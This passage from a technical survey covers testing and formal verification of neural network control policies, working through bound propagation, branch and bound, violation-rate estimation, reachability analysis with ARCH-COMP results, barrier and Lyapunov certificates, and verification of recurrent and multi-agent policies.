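Other testers have used the rule that a car should slow down by 25% in rain, which Eniser and colleagues cite as an example of human driving knowledge. A policy that slowed down in rain would fail the "same action" rule if a tester applied it to speed, while a policy that kept its speed would fail the 25% rule. The "same action" rule also misses real faults, such as a network steering off the road in both sunshine and rain, because the network takes the same action in both.

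Eniser and colleagues tried a similar rule on whole runs in Highway. The rule reported a bug if the policy succeeded in a harder situation but chose a different first action in the easier one. They ignored its incorrect reports, but it still found only 40.3 avoidable failures on average, compared with 71.2 for their own oracle.

Thresholds are another source of error. DeepTest allows a small difference between the two outputs, and someone has to choose the limit. MORLOT, a test generator for driving policies, measures how badly a run violates each requirement and reports a failure when the violation exceeds a limit set by the user. If the requirement is to stay at least two metres from other cars and the limit is half a metre, a gap of 1.4 metres counts as a failure but a gap of 1.6 metres does not.

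The problem persists in recent work on robots whose policies turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) introduces five relations that complement ordinary success checks by judging how a robot carries out a task as well as whether it succeeds. People still have to tune the relations' thresholds, and the paper leaves automatic tuning to future work.

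The generator that joins parts of two recorded runs does so only where both runs pass through states it classes as similar, to avoid creating impossible situations. Similar states are not identical, so testers still have to run the policy to check the result. DeepHunter makes only small changes to images to preserve their meaning, but its designers have to assume that the changes are small enough.

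A test can be solvable without being realistic. In their study of fault diversity, Mazouni and colleagues test the walking robot on courses whose obstacles are far enough apart for an ideal policy to pass them all. This rules out impossible tests, but it doesn't show that the robot will meet such courses in use. Similarly, if a simulator makes a car appear from nowhere 30 metres ahead, a good driver might avoid it. A policy that hits the car has failed a solvable test, but one that couldn't occur on a real road.

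Eniser and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from an ordinary situation and applying random actions, so that every new situation follows the simulator's rules. However, the policy would never choose many of those actions, so the resulting fault may be real but lie in a state that the policy hardly ever reaches on its own.

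## Proving a property of a single decision

A single-decision property might be that a robot never drives forward when its sensors show an obstacle straight ahead. Because of sensor noise, infinitely many readings can correspond to that situation, and a proof has to cover all of them.

### The problem and a small example

Given a network f, an input region X and a set Y of unsafe outputs, a verifier proves the property by showing that no x in X gives f(x) in Y. X is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input variable, and Y is usually defined by comparing the scores of different actions. Some papers, including the survey by Landers and Doryab, use Y for the safe outputs instead.

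Suppose the robot's policy has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both lie between −1 and 1. The score for driving forward is

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The only other action, turning, always scores 3.5. The policy picks the action with the higher score, so Y contains every output in which the forward score is at least 3.5.

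### Solving the constraints exactly

A ReLU is a straight line on either side of 0, so a verifier can treat the two sides as separate cases. With two ReLUs there are four cases:

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Forward score | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2x₁ | 2 |
| positive | not positive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| not positive | positive | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| not positive | not positive | 0 | 0 |

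The forward score never exceeds 2, so the robot never drives forward.

Two kinds of general-purpose solver automate this. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes logical statements such as "if t > 0 then r = t, and if t ≤ 0 then r = 0", and looks for values that satisfy all of them and also put the output in Y. A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver works with inequalities and gives each ReLU a switch z that is either 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input t lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output r has to satisfy

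r ≥ 0, r ≥ t, r ≤ uz, r ≤ t − l(1 − z)

Setting z to 1 forces r to equal t, and setting it to 0 forces r to be 0.

Both kinds of solver are exact, but the number of cases can double with every ReLU. Each ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, cases. Solvers rule out most of these without examining them one by one, most easily by calculating limits on the output of each part of the network.

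### Interval and linear bounds

The simplest limits are intervals. If a number lies between l and u, multiplying it by a positive weight w gives a result between wl and wu. A negative weight swaps the two ends. The verifier adds up the intervals that enter each node, applies the ReLU to both ends of the sum, and repeats this for the next layer.

In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie between −2 and 2, so their ReLUs each lie between 0 and 2. The forward score is therefore at most 4, which is above 3.5, so the verdict is "unknown". The bound of 4 is too high because the calculation ignores that both expressions use the same x₂. The first reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1 and the second only when x₂ is −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once.

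Linear bounds keep track of such connections. They replace each ReLU with two straight lines, one that never rises above it and one that never falls below it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, give the standard formula for a ReLU whose input h ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u:

αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l) / (u − l)

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. If h can't change sign, the ReLU is already a straight line and needs no approximation.

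With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is h/2 + 1. Adding the upper lines for the two ReLUs gives

(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2

The two x₂ terms cancel, and x₁ is at most 1, so the forward score is at most 3, which proves the property. In larger networks, verifiers usually start from the output and substitute such lines layer by layer until only the inputs remain.

The result is still higher than the true maximum of 2. If turning scored 2.8 instead of 3.5, the property would still hold, but these linear bounds couldn't prove it.

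### Branch and bound

When the bounds are inconclusive, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller ones and calculates new bounds for each.

Splitting the range of x₂ at 0 is enough to make the interval calculation work in the original example. If x₂ lies between 0 and 1, then x₁ + x₂ is still at most 2, but x₁ − x₂ is now at most 1, so the forward score is at most 3. In the other half of the range, these two bounds swap, so the score is again at most 3. This is below 3.5, which proves the property.

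More splitting gives tighter limits. If each slice of x₂ has width w, the interval calculation gives an upper limit of 2 + w on the forward score. If turning scores only 2.1, the slices have to be narrower than 0.1, which takes 32 slices if the verifier keeps halving them. If turning scores exactly 2, the two actions can tie, and no number of slices will settle the question. Verifiers that split inputs therefore usually stop at a set minimum slice size.

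Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. With x₂ split at 0, linear bounds limit the forward score to about 2.67, which would be enough to show that turning scores higher in the case where it scores 2.8.

Splitting input ranges works best when a policy has few inputs. For a navigation policy with 22 inputs, halving every range once creates more than four million boxes. Verifiers can instead split on whether a ReLU's input is positive, as in the table of four cases. This process always ends, because a network has a finite number of ReLUs, but it can take exponentially many steps.

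Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe how current tools combine these ideas. α,β-CROWN automatically adjusts the slopes α to tighten its linear bounds, and adds inequalities, called cutting planes, that exclude impossible combinations. On smaller networks it also uses a MILP solver, with its bounds supplying the l and u in the inequalities above. If NeuralSAT finds that one ReLU can't be positive while another is zero, it skips every later case with that combination. NNV first runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs, since a counterexample found this way makes a proof attempt unnecessary.

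A verifier is sound if it never reports a false proof, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. A verifier that only computes bounds is sound but incomplete. Splitting on ReLUs until every remaining case is linear makes it complete as well.

### Why the worst case is hard

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) sets out the argument that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. The argument comes from the developers of Reluplex, an early verifier, and turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Solving it means finding out whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

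Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. If a clause has the three parts q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The result is 0 if all three parts are false and 1 otherwise. The last layer adds the results for all n clauses, and Y contains only the output n. A counterexample is therefore a solution to the puzzle, and a proof shows that it has no solution.

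This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1. If every variable could be one half, the parts of each clause would add up to 1.5, so every clause would count as true. Marzari and colleagues assume inputs of 0 or 1 for simplicity and note that the argument extends to ranges of values.

A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would thus be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and on the many other problems that can be converted to 3-SAT and for which nobody knows a fast general method. However, this difficulty only concerns the hardest cases. Despite the 10⁹⁰ combinations in an ACAS Xu network, α,β-CROWN proved a property for two of these networks in less than 90 seconds each.

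### Measuring how much of a region is unsafe

The property covers a distant intruder that is much slower than the aircraft. The networks choose the advisory with the lowest score, and the property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest, and therefore worst, score. According to Marzari and colleagues, 34 of the 45 networks violate it. A network counts as violating the property whether it fails at a single point or over half the input region, so the verdict doesn't help an engineer choose among the 34. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about improving a network, since one counterexample gives little information about how vulnerable the network is.

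ProVe instead measures the unsafe share of X, called the violation rate. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli introduced both in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. ProVe divides X into boxes and calculates an interval for each action's score in each box. If one action's interval lies entirely below another's, the policy never chooses the first action in that box. ProVe records boxes that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe and splits the rest, down to a minimum size. The boxes are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many at once.

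Splitting also overcomes a weakness of comparing separate intervals. Suppose x₁ ranges from −1 to 1, driving forward scores x₁, and turning scores x₁ + 0.1. Turning always scores higher, but the two intervals, −1 to 1 and −0.9 to 1.1, overlap almost completely. ProVe would need boxes less than 0.1 wide to prove this. Other verifiers add a layer that subtracts one score from the other. With linear bounds, x₁ cancels out and the difference is exactly 0.1.

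As Mazouni and colleagues note, ProVe needs the policy's weights but doesn't need a model of how the environment behaves, so the violation rate weights all inputs in X equally. Corsi and colleagues still call it an upper bound on the probability of failure. To support this, they recorded 10,000 runs of Cart Pole and found that the policy rarely visited the inputs that caused violations. The rate therefore overstated the danger for that policy, but this doesn't establish a general bound, since another policy might visit its unsafe inputs often.

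The violation rate can still reveal differences between policies that earn the same reward. Corsi and colleagues trained six aircraft policies that all earned the maximum reward, then checked whether they ever turned towards a nearby intruder. The violation rates ranged from about 50% to about 5%, and the estimated collision rates fell in the same order, from 14.21% to 0.72%. But they estimated collisions by comparing the policies' actions with the correct ones in a set of dangerous situations, without simulating the flights that followed. Both measures are therefore based on single decisions, so their agreement is less surprising.

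A controller can also check each new input against a list of unsafe boxes and override the policy if it finds a match. Corsi and colleagues found that, when the violation rate was low, this search was fast enough for a robot arm that takes about 0.01 seconds per movement. At a violation rate of about 12%, it took roughly a second, which would have delayed the arm.

### Mapping the unsafe inputs

The preimage of Y is the set of all inputs in X that produce an output in Y. For example, suppose that turning scores only 1 in the robot example. Driving forward then scores at least as high as turning in the strip where x₁ is at least ½, and in two small triangles next to it, where x₁ is between 0 and ½ and x₂ is within x₁ of either 1 or −1. These regions make up the preimage. The strip has an area of 1 and the triangles together add 0.25. X has an area of 4, so the violation rate is 31.25%.

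An exact method finds the preimage by working through every part of X in which the network is linear, and the number of these parts can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* that the exact map for the aircraft task mentioned earlier needed 131 pieces on average. The approximate maps, which leave out about a tenth of the region, needed as few as 15, so they are much easier for an engineer to interpret.

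PREMAP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, builds its approximations from linear bounds. An under-approximation contains only unsafe inputs but may miss some. In the example, lower lines with slope α = 1 for both ReLUs give a lower bound of 2x₁ on the forward score. Every input with 2x₁ ≥ 1 is therefore unsafe, and these inputs form exactly the strip, which covers 80% of the preimage. With α = 1 for the first ReLU and α = 0 for the second, the lower bound is x₁ + x₂, and the inputs for which it is at least 1 cover only 40%. PREMAP searches for the slopes whose under-approximation covers the most of the preimage.

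An over-approximation contains every unsafe input and perhaps some safe ones. The earlier upper bound, x₁ + 2, is at least 1 everywhere in X, so the first over-approximation is all of X. Splitting x₂ at 0 shrinks it to three quarters of X. PREMAP keeps splitting and can stop at any time with a valid result.

An over-approximation of the unsafe inputs can prove an upper bound on their share, and an under-approximation of the safe inputs can prove a lower bound on theirs. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a network assigns vehicles to four parking lots and must choose the first lot for at least 90% of the positions inside it. If an under-approximation of the positions where the network chooses correctly covers 90% of the lot, it proves the requirement, although the network may still choose the wrong lot for a few positions.

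### Why counting is harder than finding

Each solution to the puzzle corresponds to exactly one counterexample in the 3-SAT network, so a program that could count the counterexamples could also count the solutions to any such puzzle. Counting counterexamples is therefore #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P, the class of problems that count the solutions to NP problems. Like the original argument, this applies to inputs with a limited number of possible values, such as numbers rounded to three decimal places. Listing all the unsafe regions is at least as hard as counting, because adding up their sizes gives the number of counterexamples.

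Estimating the number of counterexamples to within a factor of two is no easier than deciding whether any exist. Such an estimate must be zero when there are none and above zero when there are some, so it also answers the yes-or-no question.

The exact algorithm in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* uses a verifier to check whether each box contains an unsafe input and whether it contains a safe one. If it contains both, the algorithm halves the box and repeats the checks on each half. This worked for networks with two inputs and 64 hidden ReLUs, although it took more than three hours. With five inputs, it didn't finish within a day.

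### What the probabilistic methods give up

CountingProVe, from the same paper, counts counterexamples exactly in only a small part of X. It samples counterexamples, cuts the box so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. After s cuts, the remaining box is small enough for an exact count. Each counterexample had a 1 in 2ˢ chance of ending up in this box, so multiplying the count by 2ˢ gives the right total on average.

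A single estimate can be far too high, so CountingProVe divides it by 2^β, where β is a small positive number. The expected result is then the true rate divided by 2^β, and the chance that the result exceeds the true rate is at most 1 in 2^β. CountingProVe repeats the process t times and keeps the lowest result. The chance that this result exceeds the true rate is at most 2^(−βt), which is about 0.8% for β = 0.02 and t = 350. Applying the same method to the safe inputs gives an upper limit on the violation rate.

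For one ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe took about four hours to place the violation rate between 0.45% and 5.01%. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), a later paper, also tested a million random inputs to the same network in 0.6 seconds and found that about 0.75% were unsafe. A standard statistical bound puts the true rate within 0.17 percentage points of that figure with 99% confidence. If engineers only need the size of the unsafe region and can accept some uncertainty, plain sampling is the better choice here. However, it doesn't show where the unsafe inputs are, and it can't prove that there are none.

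The main method in that later paper, ε-ProVe, uses sampling to draw a map. It tests random inputs from a box and calls the box safe if all of them are safe. Suppose that less than a fraction R of the box is really safe. The chance that n samples are all safe is then less than Rⁿ. To keep this chance below δ, the number of samples has to be at least

n = ln δ / ln R

For R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, n is 1,379, but the guarantee then covers only one box. Marzari and colleagues use 3,500 samples per box so that it can hold for 10,000 boxes at once.

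Even when the guarantee holds, up to 0.5% of the volume of each "safe" box may be unsafe. With several inputs, a region that small can still cover a wide range of each one. For example, an unsafe pocket that spans a third of the box along each of ACAS Xu's five inputs takes up only 0.4% of its volume. A sound verifier would never certify such a box as safe.

RF-ProVe, which Marzari, Bicego and colleagues introduced in 2025, aims to map the inputs that produce a target output using fewer pieces. It labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network, trains many small decision trees on them, and keeps the boxes in which every labelled input has the target output. It then tests new samples from these boxes. On Lunar Lander, this testing reduced the share of wrongly included inputs from 3.54% to 0.3%. On Dubins Rejoin, RF-ProVe covered 90% of the target region with 136 boxes, while PREMAP covered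 79% with 1,002.

RF-ProVe skips the second step for boxes that already contain enough of the original samples. The formula for n assumes that the box was fixed before the samples were drawn, but these boxes come from trees fitted to the original samples. The guarantee is therefore more convincing for boxes that RF-ProVe tested on new samples.

### Attention and softmax

Transformers contain operations that don't break up into straight lines. Their attention mechanism compares parts of the input by multiplying numbers that both depend on the input. The softmax function turns the resulting scores s₁, s₂, … into positive weights that add up to 1:

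pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

The network then uses these weights to average a set of values.

With ReLUs, a verifier can keep splitting until it has a finite list of cases that are each exactly linear. A product of two varying numbers has no such list, because it stays curved however small the ranges become. Each time both ranges are halved, the gap between the best linear bounds shrinks to a quarter, but it never reaches zero. Splitting can still prove a property that holds by a clear margin.

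Softmax also makes interval bounds too wide. If two scores each lie between 0 and 1, each weight lies between about 0.27 and 0.73. The weights add up to 1, so if both values to be averaged are 10, the result is always 10. The interval calculation bounds each weight separately, so it allows anything from 5.4 to 14.6. Errors like this carry over into the next layer, and transformers have many layers.

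A transformer policy may also read a long history of observations. In Lunar Lander, where each observation has eight numbers, a policy that reads 100 past observations would have 800 inputs for a single decision. The analyst has to decide which histories belong in X, and a box around one recorded history contains many histories that could never occur.

Some tools accept transformers despite these problems. In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the teams behind α,β-CROWN and PyRAT list transformers as a supported network type. α,β-CROWN can also apply branch and bound to functions other than ReLU. Support means a tool can calculate valid bounds, but these may be too loose to prove anything useful. PyRAT's developers describe it as complete only for ReLU networks. Marzari and colleagues list transformers as an open challenge in their survey, explaining that existing methods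 don't scale well and don't capture how a transformer policy uses its history.

### What a proof about one decision leaves open

Proving that the robot never drives forward inside X doesn't show that turning is safe, because there may be a wall to the left. The analyst can add a second property for that case, but has to think of it first. In the aircraft experiment by Corsi and colleagues, a network that satisfied all 15 standard properties still had an estimated collision rate of 0.56%, only slightly lower than the 0.72% of the best policy they trained themselves.

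The proof also applies only inside X. If X covers obstacles between one and two metres away, the proof does not cover what the policy does at 90 centimetres, a distance the robot may reach through its own earlier actions. Making X larger helps only if the property is still true across the larger set and the verifier can still prove it.

A whole run can be proved safe by finding a set of safe states that includes every starting state and that the policy's actions never leave. A single-decision verifier can determine which actions the policy may choose in those states, but working out where the actions lead requires a model of the environment.

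## Proving a property of a whole run

Let X₀ be the set of starting states and sₜ the state after t steps. A policy is safe over whole runs if,

for every s₀ in X₀ and every t ≥ 0, sₜ is not unsafe

Many tools check a fixed number of steps rather than every t, which leaves open what happens afterwards.

### Following all the runs at once

Reachability analysis works with sets of states instead of single states. The tool starts with the initial set X₀, bounds the actions the policy can choose from any state in that set, and uses a model of the environment to calculate a new set that contains every possible next state. It then repeats these steps from each new set.

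Each set is an over-approximation. If none overlaps the unsafe region, the tool has proved the property. If one overlaps, the verdict is "unknown", because the overlap may contain only states that no run reaches. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, therefore simulates random runs first to look for a real violation. If a run violates the property, CORA repeats it with reachability analysis, since an ordinary simulation is not exact enough to count as proof.

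For a requirement to reach a goal, overlap isn't enough. The whole computed set has to lie inside the goal region.

### How the bounds grow

Suppose the state is a single number x, a cart's distance from the middle of a track. The policy chooses the action u = x, and the next state is x − 0.5u, so every step halves the distance.

A simple tool bounds the policy and the environment separately. If x lies between −1 and 1, so does u. The largest next state these two ranges allow is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, from x = 1 and u = −1. This combination can't occur, because the policy chooses u = 1 when x = 1, but the tool has kept only the ranges. The same thing happens at every later step, so the range grows by half each time:

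| Steps | True range | Range from separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.25 to 0.25 | −2.25 to 2.25 |
| 5 | −0.03 to 0.03 | −7.6 to 7.6 |
| 10 | −0.001 to 0.001 | −58 to 58 |

Splitting the starting range into narrower boxes is a remedy that requires a lot of computation. A narrow box also becomes 58 times as wide after ten steps, so it would take 58 starting boxes to keep each final box no wider than the original range. With four variables that all behaved like x, it would take 58⁴ boxes, or more than 11 million.

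Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, point out that using separate bounds amounts to treating the policy as an adversary that can choose the most harmful action in its range. In their example with two state variables, the system settles at a resting point without the policy, and the policy makes it settle faster. Even so, separate bounds can't identify any box around the resting point that the state never leaves.

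A better method bounds the action separately on each edge of the box, since the state can only leave by crossing an edge. It proves that the state stays inside any box whose width is between 0.5 and 1.25 times its height. Substituting the policy's formula into the equations raises the upper limit to 2.5.

### Tracking what depends on what

In the cart example, the same substitution turns x − 0.5u into 0.5x, and the error disappears. A neural network has no formula this simple, but the linear bounds used for single decisions can be substituted instead. Suppose a verifier shows that u always lies between x − 0.1 and x + 0.1. The next state then lies between 0.5x − 0.05 and 0.5x + 0.05. After ten steps, the computed range is about −0.1 to 0.1. Bounding x and u separately, with the same uncertainty about u, would give about −63 to 63.

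State variables can also depend on each other. For example, a square of possible positions might turn by 45 degrees at each step. A tool that stores only an upright box has to draw a larger one around the tilted square, so the box becomes about 1.41 times as wide at each step. After eight steps, the real square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls reachability "concrete" when a tool keeps only a box after each step, and "symbolic" when it expresses later states in terms of the starting state. The symbolic approach preserves the connections between variables and between steps. In effect, the tool analyses one very deep network that contains a copy of the policy and of the environment's equations for every step.

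Proving a property of a whole run can take a long time. One of the competition tasks described below requires a small vehicle to reach a target within 50 decisions. Two tools that encode the policy and the environment together as a mixed-integer problem took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds to prove that it does. CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues' tool, took 79 seconds. It uses boxes by default and switches to symbolic bounds only at steps where the check fails. CORA took 13 seconds. It stores sets as polynomial zonotopes, which are shapes that record how the variables depend on each other. Akinwande and colleagues think this helps when the set of possible states rotates.

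CLIPPER can also split the set of states partway through a run, which isn't possible when analyzing a single decision. On two tasks, with the same number of splits, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states did.

Another way to save time is to track only the linear part of the dependence between state and action. Jafarpour and colleagues did this for a line of vehicles with up to 200 state variables.

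### What the tools can prove

The annual ARCH-COMP competition has a category for systems controlled by neural networks. Five tools took part in 2025 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results a year later for four of them, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, on the same 12 tasks. The table shows the 2026 verdicts and the number of decisions in each run, calculated from the run's length and the time between decisions.

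| Task | Decisions | Length of run | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 50 | 5 s | Proved (four tools) |
| TORA, a cart on a spring | 10 or 20 | 5 or 20 s | Proved for all three policies |
| Unicycle, a small vehicle | 50 | 10 s | Proved (three tools) |
| VerticalCAS, aircraft advisories | 10 | 10 s | Depends on the climb rate and the pilot |
| Single pendulum | 20 | 1 s | Proved (three tools), violated (immrax) |
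| Double pendulum | 20 | 0.4 or 1 s | One policy proved, one violated |
| Airplane | 20 | 2 s | Violated |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 30 | 3 s | Proved (three tools), immrax result unclear |
| Quadrotor | 50 | 5 s | Proved (two tools) |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | 40 s | Unknown |
| Navigation around an obstacle | 30 | 6 s | Proved for both policies |
| Cart Pole | 500 | 10 s | Proved only for fewer starting states |

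The verdicts hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, but JuliaReach became faster. Its proof for one double-pendulum policy went from 40 minutes to 14.

Docking remained unsolved in both years. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its requirement, the only nonlinear one, which sets a speed limit that rises with the spacecraft's distance from the other craft. However, CORA's developers report that their computed set grew uncontrollably during the run, so a simpler requirement might not have made a proof possible. JuliaReach did find a proof when the range of starting speeds was half as wide.

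Cart Pole is difficult partly because the policy acts 500 times, once every 0.02 seconds, and the errors can build up at each step. The pole's angle must also stay within 0.001 radians (about 0.06 degrees) of upright during the last two seconds, whereas Gymnasium's version allows a lean of up to 12 degrees. CORA proved that the policy meets this requirement after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume across the four variables.

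JuliaReach proved the quadrotor requirement only after its developers cut each of six starting ranges to 1% of its width, which left a trillionth of the original volume. CORA proved the requirement for the full ranges in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour to do the same and had to split the starting states into 1,024 boxes.

The training method can make a policy easier to verify. The navigation task has two policies with the same architecture, one trained on individual states and the other on sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to prove the requirement for the policy trained on individual states and 2.3 seconds for the one trained on sets. JuliaReach succeeded only with the policy trained on sets. This comparison covers only one pair of policies, so the benefit may differ for others.

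All the competition networks are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues note that tools can analyse larger networks in isolation.

### Requirements about the order of events

Reachability analysis can also handle some requirements in temporal logic. Suppose a delivery robot must collect a parcel before it enters the lift. An automaton, a small machine with a few states, can record the robot's progress as "no parcel yet", "parcel collected" or "rule broken". Entering the lift without a parcel moves the automaton to "rule broken".

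The tool combines the automaton with the model of the environment into a product, in which each state contains both the robot's situation and the automaton's state. The original rule holds if no run reaches a product state marked "rule broken", so the tool can treat the rule as an ordinary safety property.

A requirement such as "eventually reach the destination" needs a different check, because no finite part of a run can violate it. In a finite model, an endless run must revisit some state, so the tool looks for loops that avoid the destination.

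To use this method on a continuous environment, engineers usually group its states into a finite number of cells. This can create false loops. If a car takes three steps to cross a cell, the cell gets a transition to itself, so in the model the car can stay there forever.

The product can also become very large. If the robot has to visit ten rooms in any order, the automaton must track which rooms the robot has visited, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A model with a million states then grows to about a billion. Marzari and colleagues say that this growth makes formal verification intractable for long runs or environments with many variables.

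### Grouping states by conditions

Predicate abstraction takes a list of conditions, called predicates, and groups together states that satisfy the same ones. With n predicates, there are at most 2ⁿ groups, even if there are infinitely many states.

For example, a robot moves along a corridor with numbered squares. It starts on square 0, 1 or 2, and stairs begin at square 8. The policy moves right on squares 0 to 4, left on 5 and 6, and right again on 7. The robot never reaches square 7, because it turns back at 5.

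The predicate "at square 8 or beyond" alone creates two groups, squares 0 to 7 and the stairs. The policy moves right on square 7, so it can move from the first group to the second. The abstraction therefore contains a path from the start to the stairs that the robot can't actually follow. Adding the predicate "at square 5 or below" removes that path. From squares 0 to 5, the policy always moves to another square in that range, which proves that the robot never reaches the stairs.

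To find the transitions between groups of states, a tool checks whether there is a state in the first group where the policy chooses an action that leads to the second. This check involves a single decision and the environment's rules, and an SMT solver can perform it. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann developed this approach for neural policies in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, using faster, approximate tests to avoid many of the solver calls.

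Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice of predicates by using false paths, like the one through square 7, to find new predicates. In their experiments, no other approach proved any policy safe. The method still needs the network's weights and a formal model of the environment. Mazouni and colleagues also note that most of the original speed-ups work only for ReLU networks.

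### Certificates

A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state and makes it possible to prove something about endless runs by checking one step. A barrier certificate B separates the states a run can reach from the unsafe ones. If s′ is the state that follows s under the policy, B must satisfy three conditions:

B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state

B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state

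B(s′) ≤ 0 whenever B(s) ≤ 0

A run starts with B at or below zero, and no step can raise it above zero, so the run never becomes unsafe. In the cart example, where x′ = 0.5x, suppose distances above 2 are unsafe. Then B(x) = x² − 1 meets all three conditions. If x² is at most 1, then B(x′) = 0.25x² − 1 is at most −0.75.

A Lyapunov function V shows that a system settles at a goal g. It must satisfy

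V(g) = 0, and V(s) > 0 and V(s′) < V(s) for every other state s

Under these conditions, every run approaches g if V and the system's equations are continuous and the runs stay within a bounded region. For the cart, V(x) = x² works, because each step lowers it by 0.75x².

Finding such a function by hand is difficult for a complicated system, so researchers often train a second neural network to act as the certificate. Training checks the conditions only at sampled states, and the network may violate them at states between the samples. A verifier therefore has to prove that the conditions hold over the whole region, with the policy, the environment and the certificate combined into one function. Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates shift the work of verification without removing it.

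The Lyapunov condition is especially hard to prove near the goal, where V barely decreases. If the verifier's bounds are off by 0.01, it can prove a decrease for the cart only where 0.75x² is greater than 0.01, or more than about 0.12 from the goal. The verifier can then prove that the cart gets this close, but another argument is needed to show that the cart stays there.

A certificate can also help control the system while it runs. A shield checks each action that the policy proposes and replaces any that would lead to an unsafe state. With a barrier certificate, it could accept an action only if B remains at or below zero. An acceptable replacement must always exist, so the shield of a fast robot has to intervene well before the robot reaches a wall. The guarantee applies to the policy and shield together, and if the shield keeps overriding a bad policy, the robot may be safe but never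 finish its job. Marzari and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small environments with a finite number of states.

### Policies with memory

A recurrent policy's memory is a list of numbers that it updates at every step. If a verifier bounds each number separately, the bounds can include combinations that no real history produces.

Suppose a driving policy stores two numbers. The first is 1 if the last traffic light was red and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if it was green and 0 otherwise. A box that covers both values of each number also includes the case where both are 1. If the policy would drive into a junction in that case, the verifier finds a counterexample that can't happen.

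One solution is to unroll the network, making a separate copy for each step so that a verifier for ordinary networks can analyse the copies together. Mazouni and colleagues describe RNSVerify, a tool that does this with mixed-integer programming. It can feed in all the observations at the start or supply each one only when the copy for that step uses it. The second method was faster in every experiment because it uses fewer variables and constraints. RNSVerify covers only a limited number of steps, needs a linear model or linear approximation of the environment, and scales poorly.

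Other methods replace the memory with a finite set of values. A memory of 64 numbers would have 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, combinations even if each number could take only two values. Knowing which memories can occur would not solve the whole problem, because, as Marzari and colleagues point out, describing exactly which of them lead to unsafe actions is at least as hard as the counting problem for ordinary networks.

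### Teams of policies

Five robots that can each be in 1,000 states have 10¹⁵ joint states between them. Checking each robot separately avoids having to check every joint state. Marzari and colleagues' definition of safety for cooperating agents allows this, because the team violates its requirement if at least one agent does so on the basis of its own observations and memory.

Checking each agent separately can miss failures that agents cause only in combination. Suppose a lift can carry 100 kilograms, and a verifier proves that each of two robots never weighs more than 60 kilograms with its load. Neither robot can overload the lift alone, but together they could weigh up to 120 kilograms. If the verifier proves a limit of 50 kilograms for each robot, the two proofs are enough to show that the pair cannot overload the lift.

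A proof about one agent can also depend on assumptions about the others. For example, two robots approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides, and a verifier proves that each can pass safely if the other waits. Both proofs are correct, but the robots collide if neither waits. Separate proofs establish the team's safety only if each proof holds for everything the other agents might do and the individual properties together imply the team's requirement.

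### When the model of the environment is wrong

The ARCH-COMP tasks show how much a verdict can depend on how the system is modeled. In the standard version of the single pendulum task, the policy updates its action every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the policy meets the requirement in this version. Immrax can only model a policy that reacts continuously, and the same policy violates the requirement when modeled that way. Immrax may also have reached a different verdict on attitude control, but Sasaki and colleagues report its result as violated in a table and as verified in the text.

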